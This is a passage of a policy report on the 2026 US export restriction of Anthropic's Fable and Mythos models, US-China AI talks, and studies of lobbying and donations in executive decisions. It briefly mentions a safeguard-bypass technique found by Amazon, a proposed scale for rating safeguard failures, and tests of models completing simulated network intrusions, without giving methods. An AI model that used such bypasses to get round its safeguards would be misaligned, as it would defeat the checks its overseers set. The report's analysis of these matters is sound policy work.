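In his June 26 letter, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. About 100 organizations regained access to the model, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Fable stayed restricted until Lutnick's June 30 letter, which listed three commitments from Anthropic: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for current and future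 models, and to report malicious activity.

Anthropic published its own, longer list of promises. It would give the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. Its engineers would work with government testers, and it would provide computing power for the testers' research. Anthropic had already been doing some of this for nearly two years, so it is hard to tell how much the government gained from the shutdown.

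The penalty for ending cooperation changed most. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed. Spencer Fane points out that the detailed commitments are secret and that the letter contains no criteria for a new restriction and no promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic therefore has to treat cooperation as compulsory, even though the testing program under the June 2 order is voluntary.

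Lutnick addressed the letter to Tom Brown, a co-founder who runs Anthropic's computing, rather than to Amodei. Spencer Fane's lawyers infer from this that the two sides had negotiated around the company's most politically controversial executive. That is possible, but the choice of addressee is weak evidence for it.

The settlement made the service worse for some users, because the new classifier blocks more harmless coding requests, which then go to the older Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports complaints that Fable had also become worse at basic biology questions. The article discloses that DeepLearning.AI's founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board.

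### What money could have done

A campaign donation could hardly have helped between June 9 and June 12. No member of Congress took part in the decision, and a candidate elected in November would take office almost seven months later.

A large gift to one of Trump's causes might have been more useful, because it might have got someone a call with the president, who could have overruled Lutnick. But the donor would have needed to know by Thursday night that an order was likely, and Anthropic itself seems to have learned this on Friday.

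Lobbying could have done little more, because Anthropic already had the contacts that a lobbying budget usually pays for. Its staff had worked for ten weeks with the Treasury, the Commerce Department, the White House science office and the security agencies on the approach behind the June 2 order, yet the company got no more than a few hours' warning. The strongest case for lobbying is probably that a good lobbyist might have noticed earlier how angry the Glasswing list had made officials, so that Anthropic could have repaired the relationship before the launch. That work would have had to happen in May.

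Money was more useful after the shutdown, when Anthropic needed engineers, computing power and lawyers. Anthropic could also have sued, but negotiating was more promising. The first court order in its case against the Pentagon had taken 17 days, about as long as this whole shutdown lasted, and courts have little power to review export decisions.

An outside group with a modest budget could have organized experts, paid for a legal brief or tested other models against whatever became public, but it could not have joined the talks. The most valuable use of its money would have been lobbying for a rule, in force by June, that gave developers notice and a chance to respond. That lobbying of Congress or Commerce would have had to start long before anyone had heard of Fable.

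### Rules for the next order

None of the three branches had set such rules when access returned. Commerce ended the dispute with a private agreement that applies to one company. Mayer Brown suggests the department could instead use an existing export category for new technologies to publish the technical thresholds that worry it, so that every developer would know in advance when it might need a licence. Just Security asked for public guidance on the threat and on what a company must do to get a restriction lifted.

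A bipartisan group in Congress wrote to Lutnick on June 18 to demand the legal and technical basis for the order, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, which had not confirmed who signed. A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce explicit power over remote use of controlled technology. Critics cite the bill as a sign that Commerce did not have this power in June. Passing it would make a similar order easier to defend in court but would not by itself give a developer a hearing.

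The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable and has employees in Canada, sued over the order in Washington on June 23. The company argued that the order exceeded the government's statutory powers. Commerce lifted the restriction a week later, leaving little for a judge to block. A short order may therefore end before a court can review it, even if it is unlawful, and the department can use the same legal theory again.

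Supporters of the order think speed mattered more than procedure. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out the case for stopping the exports first and judging the technical merits later. This is reasonable when the danger is serious and officials cannot check a claim overnight, but it works only if someone does judge the merits later. In this case, the government never published its evidence or a finding.

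In its June 12 statement, Anthropic argued that officials should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set by statute. It is also drafting a scale for the severity of safeguard failures with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale has four criteria: how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first, because weaker models could do the same work. A shared scale would have given the two sides specific criteria to argue about on June 12, but developers are writing this one and officials don't have to follow it.

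### Allies without access

The order made no exception for allies. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, yet British users lost the model along with everyone else. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that businesses and governments in allied countries had no warning and no remedy under their contracts. Allies also waited longer for Mythos 5. The June 26 approval covered American organizations, and at the end of the month Anthropic was still discussing access for its international partners. Many of them wanted the model to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers did.

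At the G7 summit, Amodei reportedly urged leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" over AI rules. But the shutdown gave other countries a good reason to depend less on American models. Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey in England, doubt that most of these countries can build their own. The cost of training the best models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI. Woodward and Rogoyski propose that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers they control, pool resources with neighbors and keep "open-weight" models, which anyone can download, in reserve.

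A downloaded model is the surest protection against another shutoff like the one on June 12, because no government can switch it off from abroad. But the models available to download are weaker than the best closed ones. In July 2026 the British and American testing institutes assessed Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model, on a simulated company network. It completed the full intrusion once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models, tested without their usual safeguards, succeeded six or seven times. Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, is Chinese, so an ally that used its models to avoid depending on Washington would depend on a Chinese company for new ones.

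## The US-China talks on AI

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in May 2024, then went about two years without formal talks on the subject. In 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi revived the talks and discussed AI at three meetings, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. They agreed to keep talking and to warn each other about AI incidents. The American side says they also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Neither country's legislature voted on any of this, and the two governments have published only a few sentences about it.

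### What the governments say they agreed

The 2024 talks took place in Geneva on May 14. Both sides called them "constructive" (Xu and Yang, 2024, *Mechanism offers platform for China, US to contribute to global AI regulation*), but they announced no major agreement, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, treats this understanding as a result of the Geneva talks. The understanding covers only the decision to use the weapons, so either country could still let AI help detect an incoming missile. Officials also agreed in 2024 to hold a second round of talks, according to a Chinese statement in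 Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, but no formal talks followed.

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. On May 19 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that the two presidents had agreed on a dialogue between their governments about AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers trade, Iran and North Korea but does not mention AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent nevertheless called upcoming talks on "AI protocols" one of the summit's three most important achievements and thought they could start within four to eight weeks.

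They took at least twice that long. On July 24 the Chinese foreign ministry was still saying it was willing to carry out the May agreement, according to *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (Global Times, 2026). On September 3, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) called the gap of more than two years since Geneva remarkable. Three weeks later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue under Trump.

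At the end of that visit, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists both in item seven. It also says the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

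| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Beijing, May 2026 | No mention of AI in the fact sheet; Bessent speaks of "AI protocols" | A dialogue on AI between the governments |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026", and an incident channel | An "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026", and an incident channel |
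| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions; "joint guardrails" | Xi calls for coordination on safety risks and for human control of AI |

The September texts are almost identical except in what they call the technology. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry kept writing "AI" and said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

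### What happened in November

The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took the "next exchange" to mean the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Bessent said beforehand that the two sides would advance the dialogue there, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. He wanted the talks to prevent misunderstandings and to let the countries share methods for testing advanced models. But American officials can share little about their cyber tests because the June order classifies them.

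Trump and Xi met on November 19 and discussed AI. Neither government appears to have announced a separate meeting of officials, so the promised exchange took place only if the presidents' conversation counts as one.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That quote limits the commitment to major actions, although he had first described it as covering all military decisions. Nobody has defined "major" or "involved". A general who approves a list of targets in the morning is arguably involved when drones attack them at night. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen,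 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

Xi's reported remarks were more general. He said the countries should guard against AI's safety risks and make sure it always stays under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A Chinese official could endorse that statement without accepting Bessent's limit on military action. In 2024 both governments announced the same commitment about nuclear weapons, which makes it easier to hold either of them to it.

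The American military meanwhile plans to use more autonomous systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026). The command is compatible with the Shenzhen understanding if "major military actions" means something like starting a war, but the two are much harder to reconcile if the phrase includes individual strikes.

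### Trump's doubts about joint rules

Before Xi arrived in Washington, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). On September 26, a day after the White House announced the dialogue, he said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He said of working more closely with China, "I would rather not integrate" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)).

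Trump could, without contradicting himself, support the dialogue and refuse to govern AI together with Xi. The September texts committed the two governments to no more than exchanging views and telephoning each other about accidents, which they can do while each makes its own rules.

Trump's remarks in November are harder to reconcile with this. On November 20 he told reporters that the technology "may be too super" and that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details or dates, and that a series of technology outages had recently led him to replace the White House cyber director. The outages may have changed his mind, or "joint guardrails" may be a grander name for the same talks. A published text with at least one shared rule would be good evidence that he had changed his mind. The two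 presidents plan to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Which agreements need a legislature

Bessent prepares the American side of the talks with China's vice premier, He Lifeng, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Both men also handle trade. Bessent's Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule on China's remote use of American chips, so his department influences both the restrictions on China and the talks about risk.

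An agreement between Bessent and He would need a vote in Congress only if it took certain legal forms. A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, which approved the New START nuclear treaty with Russia by 71 votes to 26 in 2010. An executive agreement also binds the country under international law but doesn't need that two-thirds vote. Some executive agreements, including many trade deals, need ordinary majorities in both chambers, while the president makes others under his own constitutional powers or an existing statute. The United States and the Soviet Union created their crisis hotline in 1963 with a memorandum that never went to the Senate.

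Leaders can also make a political commitment, which can be as short as a sentence in a press statement. It has no legal force, so either side can abandon it at any time, and a later president can ignore it. The AI understandings of 2024 and 2026 seem to be commitments of this kind.

Under the Arms Control and Disarmament Act, the president needs a treaty or an act of Congress before he can oblige the United States to limit its forces or weapons in a militarily significant way. A binding ban on some autonomous weapons would therefore probably have to go to Congress, but a spoken understanding with Xi would not. A president who wants to avoid a vote thus has a reason to keep the commitment vague.

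The form of an agreement also affects what the public learns. The State Department has to send binding agreements to Congress and publish most of them, and since 2023 it has had to report important non-binding documents too. An understanding that the presidents reach in conversation may leave no document to report. The 1963 memorandum specified the hotline's cable route and the equipment at each end, but the governments have not said publicly who will answer a call on the AI channel or what counts as an incident.

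In China, the standing committee of the National People's Congress ratifies treaties and other important agreements. It is very unlikely to reject one that Xi supports, so the choice of legal form matters much less there.

### How outsiders try to influence the talks

Companies have the most direct contact with the two presidents. Trump took business leaders to Beijing in May and told Xi that they were there "to pay respects" and looked forward to trade, according to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Holds a Bilat with Xi Jinping of China in Beijing* (2026). The White House's fact sheet then listed an initial Chinese purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year in farm goods. American companies got these purchases into an official text, although Trump wanted the exports for his own reasons.

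Companies had less visible influence on the AI texts. Many technology executives attended the state banquet in September, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, but no company is known to have requested anything in the sentences on AI. Developers might care more that neither text limits the training or release of models. Trump already opposed such limits, so their absence is hard to attribute to lobbying.

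**Unofficial dialogues** bring together scholars, former officials and sometimes company staff from both countries, often with foundation funding. The participants do not speak for their governments, so they can try out ideas that officials could not safely raise. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and security since 2019. Another, on the digital economy, ended in October 2025 with the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025). The agreement makes recommendations to both governments and discusses more official communication between them.

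Some of the experts' ideas later appeared in official texts. On May 12, 2026, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua proposed a way for the governments to communicate about AI incidents, and warned that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University suggested similar mechanisms two days later. The governments announced their incident channel in September.

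The match is suggestive, but officials could have thought of a hotline without scholars, because governments have used them since 1963. Chinese experts are also partly insiders. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations is affiliated with the country's intelligence ministry, so the essay it published on AI and "strategic stability" before the Beijing summit may reflect official thinking as much as influence it. The best argument for unofficial dialogues is probably that they keep specialists in contact while official talks are frozen, as they were from 2024 to 2026. This helps governments resume talks quickly once their leaders want to, but nobody has shown that a dialogue changed the wording of the 2026 agreements.

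Open letters and public appeals have produced fewer visible results. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supported it and scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. No American or Chinese text since then contains such a ban. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in an essay that slowing frontier AI would require cooperation between the two countries. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Trump dismissed fears about AI's threat to humanity as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese officials and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to help the United States. Both governments announced the dialogue about two weeks after the essay, but they had already agreed in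 May to hold it.

The same timing problem applies to testimony. Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI briefed the UN Security Council on September 23, the day Xi arrived in Washington, when officials had probably already drafted most of what the two presidents would announce. No known change in the text followed the briefing. It may have mattered more to other governments, which are not part of the bilateral talks. China says it wants the United Nations to play a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

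### Fast progress or the summit calendar

Fast progress alone did not bring the two governments together after Geneva. They held no formal talks on AI risk between May 2024 and May 2026, while the length of coding tasks that AI could handle grew roughly 64-fold at the four-month doubling rate. The presidents had agreed on a dialogue by the time of the July attack on Hugging Face, but there are no reports that the attack led to an emergency session.

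The summit schedule predicts the announcements much better. Each announcement in the table came during or just after a meeting of the two presidents, and trade took up most of the agenda at the 2026 meetings. In September they also announced tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction. Leaders at a summit need something to announce, and a dialogue on AI requires little of either side.

AI progress did influence what the presidents discussed. The Chinese institute's essay in May cited Anthropic's Mythos model as an example of AI's fast-growing risks. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) cites a May 6 Wall Street Journal report that officials were considering a dialogue led by Bessent. The report came a month after Anthropic announced Mythos. Bessent has since suggested that the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control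 and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and other non-state groups. New capabilities probably made AI urgent enough to include on an agenda dominated by tariffs, aircraft and soybeans, while the calendar and the state of trade relations determined when the governments acted.

This case gives the argument about legislatures only limited support. Presidents already led diplomacy with China, so fast progress did not take these talks away from Congress. Congress could still write the military commitment into law, which would bind the Pentagon under later presidents regardless of what Trump and Xi said in Shenzhen. In June, Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced two bills to preserve human judgment and responsibility in military uses of AI, and Senator Slotkin's bill from March would forbid letting AI launch nuclear weapons. None of the three bills has passed.

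## What research finds about money and executive decisions

Jensen Huang lobbied President Trump while the United States and China were negotiating over trade, so nobody can say exactly how much his lobbying contributed to the H200 decision. Political scientists and economists have tried to isolate the effects of money and access by comparing hundreds or thousands of decisions. Their results suggest that donors get to meet higher-ranking people and companies that support the president's party sometimes get better treatment. But nearly all of this evidence comes from decisions that left public records, unlike many of the AI decisions of 2026.

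Even large samples can give misleading results, because donors choose who gets their money. Donors often give to politicians who already agree with them, which makes gifts look more effective than they are. They may also concentrate on undecided politicians, which can make gifts look useless even when they work, because these politicians still vote with the donor less often than firm allies do.

### Donors and congressional offices

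A randomized experiment, reported in Kalla and Broockman's *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, avoids both problems. In the summer of 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal advocacy group, asked 191 House offices for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. For each meeting it had recruited about a dozen of its local members, all of whom had given to political campaigns. The group sorted the offices into sets of three similar ones and picked one from each set at random. It told those offices that the visitors were "local campaign donors" and told the others that they were "local constituents". The requests were otherwise identical.

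| Whom the visitors could meet | 127 offices told "constituents" | 64 offices told "donors" |
|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| The member or the chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Donors were only slightly more likely to get a meeting of some kind, and that difference could easily be due to chance. But they were about five times as likely to meet the member or the chief of staff. Those percentages represent only eight offices in one group and three in the other, so the true ratio could be much smaller or larger, although a gap this wide would rarely arise by chance.

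The experiment covered one party and one liberal organization, and it measured access rather than influence. Nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, at equal rates in the two experimental groups, and the House never voted on it. The organization also did not claim in its email that the visitors had given money to the member they wanted to see. Kalla and Broockman think a large check handed over in person would probably have at least as much effect.

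The result does not apply directly to the executive branch. The officials who review export licences never run for office, so they don't have to raise campaign money every two years as House members do.

### Lobbying the president's budget office

Most federal agencies must send important regulations to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) before publishing them. While OMB reviews a rule, outside groups can ask to meet its staff, and OMB generally agrees. OMB has had to keep a public log of these meetings since 1993.

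Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, examined 1,526 final rules that OMB reviewed between 2005 and mid-2011. Groups had lobbied OMB on only 126 of them. They used plagiarism-detection software to compare the text each agency sent to OMB with the text it later published. For each additional group that lobbied, the share of the text that changed was 0.6 percentage points higher, or about 12 points higher for 20 groups. Each meeting attended only by industry groups was associated with a further 2.3 points of change.

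In one example, the drug industry asked OMB in a lobbying document to delay the date on which a rule would affect an asthma drug, and the final rule gave the drug an extra year. In another, a union of administrative law judges met with OMB about a Social Security rule. The final version turned a mandatory scheduling program into a three-year pilot and removed a minimum caseload for each judge.

The study has two main weaknesses. Groups may choose to lobby on rules that OMB was going to change anyway, although the statistical model is meant to correct for this. The software also measured how much a rule changed, but not whether it changed in the direction the lobbyists wanted.

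Haeder and Yackee conclude that industry groups had influence when they lobbied alone and that public-interest groups did not, but their evidence is too weak to support the second claim. Their estimate for meetings attended only by public-interest groups was about 5 points, larger than the one for industry, but there were too few such meetings to distinguish it from zero. The scarcity of these meetings may be the more important finding. The Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* reports that 65% of participants in an earlier sample of such lobbying meetings represented regulated industries and 12% represented public-interest groups. The center favors stronger regulation, but its count fits the general pattern in the research.

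Some AI decisions go through this kind of review. The 1993 order exempts rules about military and foreign affairs, except those on procurement and exports of non-defense goods. OMB could therefore review a published rule on chip exports, and any group could ask for a meeting. It would not review Lutnick's letter to Anthropic or Hegseth's memorandum on AI contracts in this way, because neither was a regulation.

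### Campaign gifts and tariff exemptions

A tariff exemption is a closer comparison to an export licence, because companies apply for both and an executive agency decides. In 2018 and 2019 the first Trump administration imposed tariffs on nearly all Chinese imports. Companies could ask the US Trade Representative to exempt a product, and Congress had no vote on the requests. An approval exempted every company that imported the product.

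*The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2025) covers 7,015 requests from publicly traded companies, of which the office approved 14.6%. It matches these requests with what each company's political action committee gave in the 2016 elections, about two years before the tariffs. A company whose committee gave Republicans one standard deviation more for its size than a typical company's was 3.94 percentage points more likely to win an exemption. A company whose committee gave Democrats that much more was 3.40 points less likely to win one.

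The penalty for giving to Democrats, the other party, is the most revealing result. It is hard to explain if lobbyists succeed by giving officials useful information, as they often say they do. Fotak and colleagues conclude that officials rewarded supporters and punished opponents.

The amounts were very small, however. The average company gave Republicans about $2 for every $1 million of its assets, or less than $15,000 for a company with $7.3 billion in assets, a typical size in the study. An approval raised the median company's market value by about $51 million. A $15,000 gift probably did not buy something worth that much. Officials may have learned from the gifts which side a company was on, or the gifts may have accompanied friendships and favors that are not in the data.

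Other kinds of political spending had weaker or different effects:

- Companies that spent more on lobbying did better in the basic analysis, but the effect was no longer statistically clear after the researchers accounted for differences between states.
- Companies that hired lobbyists who had worked for the Trump administration, or later joined it, won more exemptions.
- Companies that gave to Trump's 2017 inauguration did not have higher approval rates.

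The official criteria still mattered. Officials almost never exempted products linked to "Made in China 2025", China's plan to lead in advanced industries, because they considered those products strategically important to China. On this evidence, political gifts helped somewhat but rarely overcame a security objection.

For comparison, the study also examined exemptions from the administration's separate tariffs on steel and aluminum. The Commerce Department handled those requests and posted them for public comment, and an inspector general oversaw the process. Across 14,671 requests, neither campaign contributions nor lobbying had any measurable relation to the outcome.

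This suggests that publicity and oversight limit political favoritism, although the two programs differed in other ways. A different agency ran the metals program and approved almost 89% of the requests in the sample, which left less room for favoritism. Both programs ran under the same administration, so other presidents might behave differently.

### What a White House visit is worth

Investors seem to value access to the president's staff. Brown and Huang used White House visitor logs to find 2,401 meetings between federal officials and executives of large and medium-sized American companies from 2009 to 2015. Over a 12-day window that began the day before the visit, their companies' shares rose 0.38% more than expected given the rest of the market, or $38 million for a company worth $10 billion. The gain was 0.51% for companies that had given more to President Obama's campaign than to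 his opponent's, and 0.27% for the others.

A visit may not cause the gain, because a company about to win a contract has more reason to visit officials and its shares might have risen anyway. Brown and Huang therefore also looked at the 2016 election, when companies with access to Obama's staff lost it. Over the next three days, these companies' shares did about 0.70% worse than those of similar companies. This is better evidence, but some of the companies may have done worse because investors expected Trump to change policies that had helped them.

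The study also found that companies received more government contracts after their meetings than similar companies without such access, and it found some evidence of more favorable regulation. Campaign gifts, lobbying and company size were all associated with a greater chance of a visit, so a smaller organization that matched a large company's donations would not necessarily get the same access.

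Obama's White House published most of its visitor records. The Trump White House stopped in 2017, so researchers who want to study visits like Huang's have to rely mostly on press reports.

### Whose views shape foreign policy

Officials who handle foreign policy and defense might be less open to outside influence than officials who handle tariffs. Lawrence Jacobs and Benjamin Page tested this in *Who Influences U.S. Foreign Policy?* (2005). They used eight surveys from 1974 to 2002 in which government officials, business leaders, labor leaders, experts and the public answered similar questions. They checked whose opinions best predicted the officials' opinions, both in the same survey and in later ones.

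Business leaders with international interests had the strongest and most consistent effect. Experts had the next strongest, though business may have influenced them as well. Labor leaders had a smaller effect, and the public had little effect once the study accounted for the other groups.

These results are evidence against the idea that foreign policy is insulated from business. But the study compared opinions, not decisions, and officials may agree with executives because they have similar backgrounds or read the same analysts. It also did not measure donations, so it cannot show whether money caused the agreement.

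### Economic and military instruments

Presidents have more freedom with some tools of foreign policy than with others. In *Sailing the Water's Edge* (2015), Helen Milner and Dustin Tingley explain this by the tools' effects at home and by how much Congress knows about them. Trade and economic aid create clear winners and losers at home, who lobby Congress, and legislators can judge the effects for themselves. A decision to send troops abroad usually has less direct effect on particular industries, and the president knows much more about it than Congress does.

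Milner and Tingley studied lobbying, congressional hearings, votes in Congress and opinion surveys. They found that interest groups were more active on economic tools of foreign policy and that Congress supported presidents more on military ones. Their evidence from votes is limited because presidents tend to avoid asking for votes they expect to lose. They also note that domestic military spending is more like an economic issue, since it brings contracts and jobs to particular districts.

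AI policy combines both kinds of decision, so the theory predicts different politics for each.

| Decision | Who has money at stake | What the theory predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Chip exports | Chipmakers, their American customers and suppliers | Heavy lobbying and an active Congress |
| Choice of AI suppliers for the Pentagon | Competing developers and contractors | Lobbying over who gets the work |
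| Rules for the military's own use of AI | Few companies directly | Wide freedom for the president and the Pentagon |
| Classified testing of models | A few developers that fear delays | Pressure from those developers, but little from Congress |

The chip case fits the prediction about lobbying, since large companies took opposite sides on the GAIN AI Act and Congress returned to the subject in 2026 with several bills. It fits the prediction about presidential freedom less well, because Trump used the 2018 export law to change chip policy repeatedly without a vote in Congress. Once Congress has delegated an economic power, the president can use it almost as freely as a military one until enough legislators agree to take it back.

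Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon belongs partly to both categories, because it was about a contract and about how the military may use AI. The theory assumes that companies mostly fight over money, but Anthropic gave up a contract to keep limits on military use. Its rivals accepted the Pentagon's wording, so the industry did not jointly press Congress to settle the question.

For classified testing, Congress's lack of information is probably the bigger obstacle. Developers knew enough about the June order to argue over its 90-day access period, but most legislators do not know what the National Security Agency's tests measure. Even a sympathetic legislator would therefore struggle to propose a better threshold.

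### Do elected officials control the security agencies?

If career officials effectively make security policy, neither campaign donations nor a change of president would influence it much. Michael Glennon, a law professor and former counsel to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, comes close to this view in *National Security and Double Government* (2014). He argues that the president, Congress and the courts appear to be in charge, while several hundred senior managers of the military, intelligence and other security agencies make most of the policy. He borrows the idea from Walter Bagehot, a Victorian journalist who distinguished between the British institutions that impressed the public and those that actually governed.

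Glennon uses this idea to explain why Obama kept many of President George W. Bush's security policies after criticizing some of them as a candidate. In his account, the officials have the expertise and the secrets, and they will be blamed more for missing an attack than for exaggerating a threat. Politicians defer to them because they too would be blamed for overruling a warning that turned out to be right. Glennon does not think the officials are conspiring.

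Critics reply that Congress controls the agencies' budgets and can punish officials who ignore it. Officials who expect a committee to object may drop a plan before the committee hears of it, so Congress can influence decisions without visibly acting. This "anticipated reactions" argument is hard to test, because officials who fear Congress can look the same from outside as those who ignore it.

In *While Dangers Gather* (2007), William Howell and Jon Pevehouse found that after the Second World War, American presidents undertook major uses of force less often when the opposing party held more seats in Congress. This suggests that presidents anticipate opposition. But a large military operation is visible and soon needs money, so the finding may not apply to a classified threshold for testing AI models, which is neither public nor expensive.

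The cases of 2026 support parts of both views. The National Security Agency kept control of the testing threshold through two drafts of the June order, as Glennon might have expected. But Trump cancelled the signing after David Sacks called him, even though the officials who drafted the order wanted it to go ahead, and that is hard to reconcile with a presidency that is mostly for show. The critics' view also has a problem. Congress did not press Hegseth when his letters about Anthropic left out an explanation the law required, which gives officials little reason to anticipate how a committee will react.

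### What AI companies report spending on lobbying

The large technology companies report spending far more on lobbying than the companies that only develop AI. Meta disclosed about $26 million for lobbying on all subjects in 2025. OpenAI's reported spending rose from $1.76 million in 2024 to about $3 million in 2025, and Anthropic's rose from $720,000 to about $3 million. Nvidia spent a roughly similar amount. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia each spent much less on lobbying than the rival AI super PAC networks spent on the 2026 elections.

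Lobbyists turn to the executive when it is about to act. Public Citizen, a consumer group that criticizes corporate lobbying, found that the number of lobbyists who reported contacting the White House about AI nearly tripled during 2023. It rose from about 320 in the first quarter to about 930 in the last, when President Biden signed his executive order on AI. Their clients probably included many companies that otherwise had little to do with AI.

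The share of filings that name an agency is a poor measure of the share of lobbying effort or money spent on it. A company reports one total for the quarter and lists the agencies it contacted under each subject, without dividing the money among them. A filing that names the House, the Senate, the White House, Commerce and Defense could represent a hundred meetings in Congress and one call to the Pentagon.

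Under the law, companies also do not have to count communications that a federal contract or licence requires, or written answers to an official's request for specific information. These exceptions would cover some exchanges between AI developers and government testers. Engineers who explain a model to officials may also spend too little of their time doing so to count as lobbyists.

Safety groups' reports can be even less complete. Many are charities, which may choose to report under tax rules that define lobbying as attempting to influence legislation. A charity that campaigned for a stricter executive order or a tighter export rule could leave that work out of its total. Comparing a safety group's reported spending with Meta's can therefore understate the group's work on executive decisions, though Meta certainly has more money and staff.

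### Decisions made in days or in secret

None of these studies examined a decision made as quickly as the export order on Fable 5, which came about a day after Amazon's warning. Some of the findings are still relevant to fast decisions. The companies in the tariff study donated about two years before the government created the exemptions. If those donations helped, the companies did not have to donate again or know that the decision was coming. An official in a hurry is also likely to call people he already knows, so existing relationships may matter more when there is little time.

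The findings on OMB are much harder to apply. Its reviews last weeks or months, and lobbyists respond to a written draft that they know is under review. Anthropic had 90 minutes, by its own account, and no draft, so skill at preparing for regulatory meetings would not have helped.

Secrecy can increase or reduce donors' influence. In the tariff study, political gifts made a difference in the program with little oversight but no measurable difference in the more open one, which gives some reason to expect more favoritism in confidential decisions such as export licences. But a company cannot ask for an exception to a threshold it does not know about, and a classified test may give officials a security reason to refuse a friend of the president. The near-automatic refusals for "Made in China 2025" products suggest that such reasons can outweigh political gifts.

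The studies also provide more evidence about companies than about advocates. A company that asks for a tariff exemption wants relief for one product, and an official can grant it without changing the overall policy. A donor who wants stricter testing for every developer is asking for a much larger change, and the companies that would bear the cost can lobby against it. In the congressional experiment, an advocacy group got better access, but there was no sign that it gained more support for its bill.

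Export licences would be the best place to look for stronger evidence. The Commerce Department decides tens of thousands of applications a year, enough to repeat the tariff study on decisions that involve national security. The chip files Congress released in November are too few, because they mostly concern two sellers, Nvidia and AMD. Researchers would need the wider set of applications, including the refusals, but the law keeps them all confidential.

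## What the cases share, and what a political donation is worth

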